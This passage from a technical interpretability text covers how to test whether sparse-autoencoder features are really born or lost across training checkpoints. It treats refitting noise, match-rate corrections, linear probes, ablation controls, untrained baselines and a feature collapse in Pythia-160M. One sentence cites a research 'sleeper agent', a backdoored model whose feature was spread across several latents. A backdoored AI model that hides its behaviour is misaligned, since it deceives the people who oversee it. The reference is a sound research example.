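The shares measured in fine-tuning can't be applied directly to pretraining. A model changes far more in the first few thousand steps of pretraining than during a short fine-tuning run, so refitting the dictionary should account for a smaller share of the early drift. Late in pretraining, neighbouring checkpoints are much more alike, and the share could be high again. Refitting only the dictionary at several points in the run, with Xu and colleagues' budget of 15 million tokens, would show how much of the late drift they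 report comes from the model.

### Seeds, samples and training runs

The dictionary's seed, the sample of activations and the model's own training run all add noise to a comparison between checkpoints. The training run is a source of noise because the same training setup with a different seed produces a different model.

| Source of noise | What to repeat | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary's seed | SAE training from new starting weights | Checkpoint, text and its order |
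| Sample of activations | SAE training or matching on other text from the same collection | Checkpoint and SAE starting weights |
| Model's training run | The model's training with a new seed | Training recipe, step and SAE recipe |

Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, vary only the starting weights in their main seed experiments, so their results don't include noise from the sample of activations. A warm-started dictionary inherits its starting weights, so different seeds probably change only which activations are used or their order.

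The choice of sample affects both the training of the dictionary and the matching of its latents. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) study the effect on matching. They keep the trained SAEs fixed, repeatedly resample the evaluation documents and calculate how much the comparison between the dictionaries varies.

Whole documents are resampled because tokens from the same document aren't independent. For example, 20,000 tokens may come from only 20 texts of 1,000 tokens each. If one of them is a court ruling, a latent for legal citations might fire 100 times in it and nowhere else. Its correlation with another latent would then depend on a single document, despite the 100 activations.

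Their method also lets a latent have more than one partner. It gives every latent a weight in proportion to its average squared activation, then moves the weight of one dictionary onto the other in the way that minimizes the average dissimilarity between old and new latents, weighted by the amount moved. A small extra term spreads the weight slightly. In the earlier example where twelve equally common month latents replace a general one, each would ideally receive a twelfth of the old latent's weight, so the change would appear as a split into twelve parts instead of one death and twelve births.

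The confidence intervals apply only to the SAEs in the comparison. A narrow interval means that other documents would give a similar result, but training SAEs with a new seed could still change the result considerably.

Retraining the model itself adds a different kind of variation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine separately trained Pythia-70M models. When an SAE from one model was used to reconstruct the activations of another, the average explained variance was negative at every internal position from layer 2 onwards. A single rotation of the activations raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. Much of the difference between runs therefore seems to be a change of coordinates.

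Explained variance mostly reflects the strongest directions, so rare features could still differ between runs after the rotation. Researchers would need to match individual latents on the rotated activations to find out.

### Calibrating changes against repeated runs

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, compared how much fine-tuning changes a model with how much two fine-tuning runs differ from each other. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions. In the main experiment, they ran the same supervised fine-tuning recipe four times with different seeds, for 29 steps each.

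One study used the base model's SAEs without retraining them, so dictionary noise couldn't affect the results. For each model, it recorded which latents at layer 14 were active together with which latents at layer 22 on 500 prompts, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is the share of pairs in either list that are not in both.

The fine-tuned models were at a distance of 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model, which means about 300 of the 10,000 pairs in each list had changed. But they were also at a distance of 0.034 to 0.038 from one another, or about 180 changed pairs. Someone who compared the base model with only one fine-tuned model couldn't tell which of the 300 changes another run would reproduce.

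Supervised fine-tuning still had a clear effect, since every run was further from the base model than any two runs were from each other. Chen and colleagues found the same in Llama-3.1-8B. The results were weaker for two other methods. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the number of runs out of four that fell outside the range of differences between runs was three after 12 steps, one after 29 and three after 60. None of the five runs with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, fell outside that range. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect a change, since a change that all runs share could be too small to stand out.

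The number of runs limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Suppose fine-tuning changed the model no more than a new seed does, so that the base model behaved like one more run. Then, among the five models (the base and four fine-tuned ones), the base model would have a one in five chance of being the one that differs most from the others. With $k$ runs, this test can't give a p-value below $1/(k+1)$, however large the difference is. Four runs give six pairwise distances, but these aren't six independent measurements because they share the same four models.

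Comparing the two methods directly gives stronger evidence. After 29 steps, all four supervised runs were further from the base model than all four DPO runs. If the methods had the same effect, the probability that all four runs of either method would be further away than all four of the other would be at most $2\times4!\times4!/8!$, or 1 in 35.

Chen and colleagues also found that rebuilding the list of latent pairs on another type of GPU could change it by about as much as a new training seed. In an earlier version of their analysis, which mixed GPU types, the number of DPO runs outside the range rose from none to two to four as training got longer. The pattern disappeared when they rebuilt everything on one type of GPU, and they withdrew the claim that DPO's effect grew with training.

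The comparison shows that the patterns of activity changed, but not that the model works differently. An intervention test confirmed that the latents involved affected the model's output, but it didn't consistently show that their role was specific to the fine-tuned stage.

*PolyPythias* includes repeated pretraining runs, which allow a similar calibration for pretraining. These runs don't share a starting model, so researchers would first measure the changes within each run, for example between steps 10,000 and 20,000, and then compare them across runs. A feature birth that recurs at a similar step in most runs is probably typical of the training recipe. If it occurs in only one run, SAE replicates trained on that run's checkpoints can show whether it comes from the model or from the dictionary.

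## Testing whether a feature really appeared or vanished

Repeated fits show how many births and deaths to expect when the model hasn't changed, but they don't show which of the recorded ones are real. An unmatched latent has at least six possible explanations, and each predicts a different result in some test:

| Explanation | What happened | Test that singles it out |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting | The new SAE divided the same activity differently | Refit on the same checkpoint: the latent goes missing there too |
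| Splitting or absorption | Several new latents cover what the old one covered | Predict the old latent's activations from a few new latents |
| Rotation | The direction turned past the cosine threshold | Compare firing patterns: they still match |
| Dead latent | SAE training left too few working latents | Check reconstruction, then refit with better preprocessing: the latent returns |
| Lower firing frequency | The latent fires too rarely to count as alive | Lower the cut-off or use more text: the latent reappears |
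| Real change | The model gained or lost the feature | Test the raw activations, without any dictionary |

Comparing latents one pair at a time can miss splitting. In the example of the twelve month latents, each new latent has a correlation of only 0.29 with the old one, but their sum has a correlation of 1. A regression of the old latent on the new ones would find this. But with 49,152 latents and 20,000 tokens, a regression can fit any pattern, so it should use only a few latents and be tested on text it wasn't fitted on. Absorption shows up as particular words on which the general latent stays off.

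With a crosscoder, researchers can use latent scaling, the test from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, to check whether other latents took over the missing latent's signal or the sparsity penalty removed it.

### Correcting a match rate for refitting

Suppose 62% of latents match between two checkpoints, and 70% match between seed replicates on one checkpoint. If a feature persists with probability $P$, and a new SAE finds a persisting feature again with probability $r$, the expected match rate is $m=Pr$. Therefore

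$$P=\frac{m}{r}=\frac{0.62}{0.70}\approx 0.89.$$

The raw match rate suggests that 38% of features vanished, and the corrected one suggests 11%.

This simple model assumes that both checkpoints are equally easy to refit. If replicates at the later checkpoint match 80% of the time, using that figure lowers the estimate to 78%. If only 60% match, the estimate is 103%, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong.

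The estimate also assumes that features that vanish are as easy to find again as those that stay, and that latents never match by chance. If 5% of latents without a true counterpart match anyway, the estimate becomes $(0.62-0.05)/(0.70-0.05)$, or 88%, so a few chance matches make little difference. Rotation is a bigger problem when researchers match by cosine similarity, because the estimate counts a feature that rotated past the threshold as vanished.

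Researchers should apply the correction separately to frequent and rare latents. These invented figures have the same overall match rates as before:

| | Match between seeds | Match between checkpoints | Estimated persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent half | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Rarer half | 45% | 34% | 76% |
| All latents | 70% | 62% | 89% |

About a quarter of the rarer features vanished, which the overall figure doesn't show. That figure is higher than the 85% average of the two halves because it gives more weight to latents that are easy to find again.

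SAEs can be much worse at recovering rare features than frequent ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fitted SAEs with 3,200 latents to synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but only 43% when their frequencies varied widely. In the second case, three other designs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The absence of a latent for a rare feature is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks that feature.

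Combining several SAEs can also reduce some of the noise before any correction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Doing this at every checkpoint would probably reduce false turnover, but it requires training several SAEs per checkpoint and would tend to leave out rare features.

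The correction estimates a total and can't identify individual births. To test one latent from the later dictionary, a researcher could look for it in five replicates at each checkpoint. Suppose it appears in all five replicates at the later checkpoint and none at the earlier one. If its chance of appearing were the same at both checkpoints, this result would have a probability of at most $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024. That is convincing for a latent chosen in advance, but in a search through 49,152 latents, as many as 48 would be expected to pass by luck. With ten replicates at each checkpoint, the expected number of lucky passes falls below 0.05.

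### Why long lineages break

Matching errors accumulate across checkpoints. Seven checkpoints have six transitions between them, so if a permanent feature matches with probability 0.9 at each transition, its lineage stays unbroken with probability $0.9^6$, or 53%. With a probability of 0.7, only 12% of lineages stay unbroken. Among 1,000 features that the model never loses, 469 lineages would therefore appear broken at 0.9 and 882 at 0.7. A feature that reappears after a break is also wrongly counted as a birth.

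These figures hold only if all features are equally easy to match. If half of them match with probability 0.95 and half with 0.45, the average is still 0.7, but 37% of lineages survive instead of 12%. Almost all the survivors come from the easier half.

One remedy is to end a lineage only after two missing checkpoints in a row. If each dictionary contains the feature independently with probability 0.9, this raises the chance that a lineage survives six transitions from 53% to 95%. With probability 0.7, the chance rises from 12% to 67%. But the rule misses real disappearances that last only one checkpoint, and it requires matching latents across longer gaps, where directions have had more time to rotate.

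### Probing the raw activations

A researcher can look for a feature without a dictionary by training a linear probe, which is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. To find out whether a model stopped representing months between steps 10,000 and 20,000, the researcher would label tokens as months or other words, train one probe on each checkpoint's activations, and compare the probes' accuracy on new text.

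The labels should come from people or a fixed rule, because labels taken from a latent's activations, like those Ge and colleagues used, carry over any mistake in how the dictionary defined the category.

Applying a probe trained on the earlier checkpoint to the later one, without retraining it, helps identify rotation. If that probe fails and a newly trained one succeeds, the model still encodes the information, but in a different direction.

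Month names are a poor test of learning because a probe could pass by memorising twelve word vectors, which even an untrained model has. A harder test is to train the probe on January to August and check it on September to December. With random word vectors, the probe should fail on the new months, but a shared "month" direction would let it succeed.

A probe's test set should contain equal numbers of both classes. Otherwise, if months make up 0.1% of tokens, a probe that always predicts "not a month" is right 99.9% of the time. A failed probe only shows that a linear classifier can't find the property at that layer. The model may now compute it one layer later, so neighbouring layers need testing as well.

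### The progress measure

Xu and colleagues track formation in the raw activations without labels. For each latent $i$, they take the 25 tokens, each in its context, that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint. They run these same examples through every earlier checkpoint and calculate how similar the resulting activations are to one another. The progress measure is

$$M_i(t)=\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(\mathcal{A}_i^t)-\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{random}}),$$

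where $\mathcal{A}_i^t$ is the set of 25 activations at step $t$, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{random}}$ contains activations for randomly chosen tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a set (300 pairs for 25 examples). If the average is 0.35 for the chosen examples and 0.30 for random ones, the measure is 0.05. If the averages later reach 0.75 and 0.30, it is 0.45.

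For most latents, the measure changed gradually. It started high for token-level latents and lower for concept-level ones. A second version of the measure compares SAE latents instead of raw activations, so refitting the SAE can affect it.

The measure can show features forming but can't detect those that vanished, because its examples are chosen at the final checkpoint. A feature that existed only in the middle of training has no latent at that checkpoint, so it has no examples and no curve.

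Choosing the 25 examples by their scores at the final checkpoint also biases the test toward showing a rise. Some of them score highly partly because of chance details of the final weights that earlier checkpoints don't share. Choosing examples at an early checkpoint and following them forward would reverse this bias, so a rise over training in both sets of examples would be much stronger evidence that the feature formed.

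It also weakens the comparison with the reversed chain. If both chains share the same final SAE, the examples are identical and the raw-activation curves don't depend on the intermediate SAEs, so the curves have to agree.

Repeated words raise the measure too. Xu and colleagues describe a latent whose 25 examples might be ten words ending in "-ing" and fifteen ending in "-ed". If these are ten copies of one word and fifteen of another, half of the 300 pairs compare a word with itself. With a similarity of 0.9 for identical words and 0.3 for all other pairs, the measure starts at 0.3, even though the model has not connected the two forms. Using each word only once would avoid this.

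The measure is also unreliable when all activations become alike. It cannot exceed 1 minus the similarity of the random examples, so if that similarity reaches 0.95, the measure is at most 0.05 for every feature. The feature collapse in the small GPT-2 model made the measure dip suddenly in this way. Plotting both averages separately makes these dips easy to recognise.

### Whether the model uses the information

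A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the rest of the model may ignore it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a tiny example, a network that adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. It computes three intermediate values:

- $i+j$;
- $i+j+k$;
- $k$.

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle value affects the answer. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the network, but changing the network's value for $i+j$ doesn't change the answer. The singular–plural information in Pythia-6.9B at step 512 is a real example of this.

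Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore remove a property from the activations and measure how the model's predictions change. In the language model BERT, a probe's accuracy was not correlated with how much the property mattered for the task. In the simplest form of removal, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ finds a direction, and the researcher subtracts the part of each activation $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

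$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}-\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

Removing almost anything from a network can do some damage, so the result needs a control with random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) applied this control to INLP, an older method that trains one probe after another and deletes the direction each one finds. In two of three cases, deleting random directions affected the main task more than INLP did, so the damage from INLP couldn't be attributed to the missing property. This did not happen with two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Giving the model the correct property back also restored performance better after these methods than after INLP, which is further evidence that the two methods removed the right information and little else.

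Removing a feature tests whether the model needs the information it carries. Patching copies the relevant part of one activation into another and tests whether that is enough to change the output. A feature that passes both tests at step 20,000 and neither at step 10,000 probably came into use between those steps.

*Crosscoding Through Time* uses the relative indirect effect to compare the effect of removing a crosscoder latent at different checkpoints. The same comparison can be made on raw activations, without relying on the dictionary, by finding a new probe direction for each checkpoint and removing it.

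However, raw increases in loss from removing features are hard to compare across checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues found that removing their persistent carriers from Pythia-160M generally raised the loss more as training went on. The carriers may have become more important, but the model's predictions also had more room to get worse as its prediction loss fell from above 5 nats at step 1,000 to about 2.9 at the end. Dividing each increase by the increase from removing a comparable group at the same checkpoint would help to separate these effects.

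The choice of comparison group also matters. In the final Pythia-410M checkpoint, removing narrow latents that fired about as often as the carriers raised the loss by 0.24 nats. This was nearly half the increase from removing the carriers, and more than the increase from removing the group matched by position in the hierarchy.

Their paper also describes the removal in two ways, as setting latents to zero in the methods section and as replacing them with their average over the batch in the results section. If a latent's activation is always 3, replacing it with the average changes nothing, but setting it to zero shifts the model's activations on every input. Broad latents, including many carriers, are the most sensitive to this choice.

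If removing one latent has no effect, the model may still use the feature, because several latents may carry it together, as Bricken and colleagues found for their sleeper agent. Showing that the model stopped using a feature therefore requires testing all the directions from which a probe can still read it.

### What an untrained model already shows

A latent can look meaningful before the model has learned anything, so the features found at step 0 are a natural baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured how high that baseline is. (The paper first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, so the two titles are not separate evidence.)

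They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the finished model;
- the step-0 checkpoint;
- the finished model with all weights replaced by random ones of the same average and spread;
- the same, but with the trained input and output word vectors left in place;
- a control in which every occurrence of a word gets a fresh random vector.

A language model described each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the description to judge which marked tokens should activate the latent. The random models' scores were closest to the finished model's at the larger sizes. Only the control scored near chance, so a consistent vector for each word seems to be enough for good scores.

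The finished and random models differed in how many different tokens each latent responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero for a latent that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the finished model but stayed low in the random models, because their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Interpretability scores are therefore poor evidence that a feature has formed. A latent that responds to a growing range of tokens with a common meaning is better evidence.

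On several measures, the models with re-randomised weights were closer to the finished model than the real step-0 checkpoint was. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because the re-randomised models kept the scale of the trained weights. A difference between step 0 and a later checkpoint may therefore come partly from scale, which researchers can test using a re-randomised copy of the later checkpoint.

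The untrained baseline matters because the number of active latents doesn't measure how much the model has learned. In Stecher and colleagues' study, the SAEs had 3,327 active latents in the untrained Pythia-160M, 3,198 at step 1,000 and 2,408 at the end of training. The researchers also take the weak activity of some carriers at step 0 as a sign that early training partly amplifies structure in the random weights. This would support their claim only if weak activity at step 0 were more common among carriers than among other latents that fire about as often.

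### The collapse at layer 11 of Pythia-160M

The sharpest apparent extinction in these studies happens at layer 11, the last layer of Pythia-160M. The number of active latents falls from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. Stecher and colleagues examined it with several measurements, some of which don't involve an SAE:

| Layer 11 | Step 40,000 | Step 80,000 | Step 120,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
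| Active latents | 578 | 612 | 39 | 37 |
| Average length of activations | 93.9 | 62.0 | 98.8 | 108.0 |
| Largest single coordinate | 138 | 108 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Effective rank | 85 | 84 | 28 | 13 |

Separate SAEs at steps 120,000 and 143,000 both ended up with fewer than 40 active latents, so refitting noise can't explain a fall this large. The fall also remained when Stecher and colleagues moved the cut-off for counting a latent as alive anywhere between 0.1% and 5% of tokens, so the latents hadn't merely slipped below the cut-off.

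The lower three rows show that the model itself changed, because they come directly from the activations and the other three layers in the study behaved differently. In those layers, activations kept getting shorter after step 40,000, and effective rank changed much less after step 80,000. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) provides independent evidence of such a change. In the Pythia models with 160 million parameters or fewer, the last layer's activations abruptly became much more similar to one another late in training.

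But the SAE also reconstructed the layer's activations poorly. Stecher and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and calculated how much of the model's performance survived, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is as bad as replacing every activation with the average one. The SAE scored −0.33. We can't use its latents to determine which features the model has lost, because its reconstructions were worse than a constant.

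To rule out undertraining, Stecher and colleagues trained another SAE on 1.28 million activations, which they describe as ten times the usual budget. It had 38 active latents and scored 0.01. They conclude that the activations caused the collapse, not too little training. The result doesn't justify that conclusion, because 1.28 million activations is still a small budget. Heap and colleagues used 100 million tokens for SAEs with the same $k$ and the same ratio of latents to dimensions.

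Stecher and colleagues also argue that an SAE with 32 active latents can't cover activations spread almost evenly over 13 dimensions, but such activations would be easy to reconstruct. Two latents for each dimension, one for each sign, would be enough, and at most 13 of those 26 would need to be active at once. An effective rank of 13 doesn't require an even spread either. Half the variance could lie in one direction, with the other half spread over about 42 more. Low effective rank alone also doesn't make a dictionary fail, since layer 11 of Pythia-410M has an effective rank of only 6 and its SAE scores 0.58.

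A more likely cause is a large average activation. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the input to latent $i$ into a constant part and a part that varies with the text:

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the latent's encoder weights and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is much larger than the variation around it, the constant part decides which latents fire. Latents that point along $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ are nearly always on, and the rest are never on. In the extreme case, a TopK SAE uses the same $k$ latents for every token.

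For Stecher and colleagues' SAEs, that extreme is 32 latents, close to the 37 they found. They write that the same 37 or so fire on every token. That can't be literally true, because only 32 can be active at once, but it describes the same pattern. The similarity that Godey and colleagues measured is also evidence of a large average activation. If all activations have the same length and an average cosine similarity of 0.9, the average activation is three times as large as the typical variation around it.

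The SAE's design would make this worse. Stecher and colleagues' encoder formula doesn't subtract an average before encoding, and Simon and colleagues found that SAEs learn to compensate for a large average very slowly. Subtracting it beforehand removed almost all of these initial deaths in the models they tested. Nobody seems to have tried this on layer 11 of Pythia-160M, so the explanation is still a hypothesis, but it is easy to test. If a new SAE trained on centred activations has hundreds of active latents and reconstructs the layer well, most of the 573 lost latents aren't evidence of lost features. If latents are still missing, whitening (rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance) would test whether a few strong directions are the cause.

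It is also unclear whether the change harmed the model. Stecher and colleagues report that validation loss kept falling through this period and that only the SAEs revealed the event. But Godey and colleagues found that loss rose late in training in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the final Pythia-160M had a perplexity of 32.9, compared with 24.6 at its best checkpoint (lower is better). Godey and colleagues evaluated the model on several datasets, so their result is probably more reliable. A researcher could settle the question by evaluating the same checkpoints on both sets of text.

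Stecher and colleagues note that the failure at this one layer inflates their overall count of late deaths. It also affects the share of active latents linked to a carrier by nested firing patterns. In Pythia-160M, this share rose from 45% to 62% between steps 80,000 and 120,000, mostly because the total number of active latents fell from 3,115 to 2,295. Layer 11 accounts for 70% of that fall. The number of linked latents grew only from 1,396 to 1,415.

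### A procedure for testing a birth or death

The cheap checks come first, because they can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. Check that both dictionaries reconstruct their checkpoint well, including the effect on the model's predictions. If either one fails, repair it before counting anything.
2. Measure how often the latent fires at both checkpoints, with a lower cut-off and with extra text that contains the property.
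3. Match by direction and by firing pattern. Then try to predict the missing latent from a few latents in the other dictionary.
4. Fit several seed replicates at both checkpoints, or run null steps for a warm-started chain. A birth should recur in the later replicates and be absent from the earlier ones, more often than luck allows for latents that fire about as often.
5. Check the next checkpoint on each side, so that one missed match doesn't count as a death.
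6. Train probes on the raw activations at both checkpoints, using labels that don't come from a dictionary. Include words the probe hasn't seen, neighbouring layers and an untrained model.
7. Remove the property at both checkpoints and compare the damage with that from random directions. If the probe succeeds at both checkpoints but removal matters only at the later one, the model began to use the information in between; the information itself was already there.
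8. Repeat the test in other training runs before calling the change typical of the model family. One run can only support a claim about that run.
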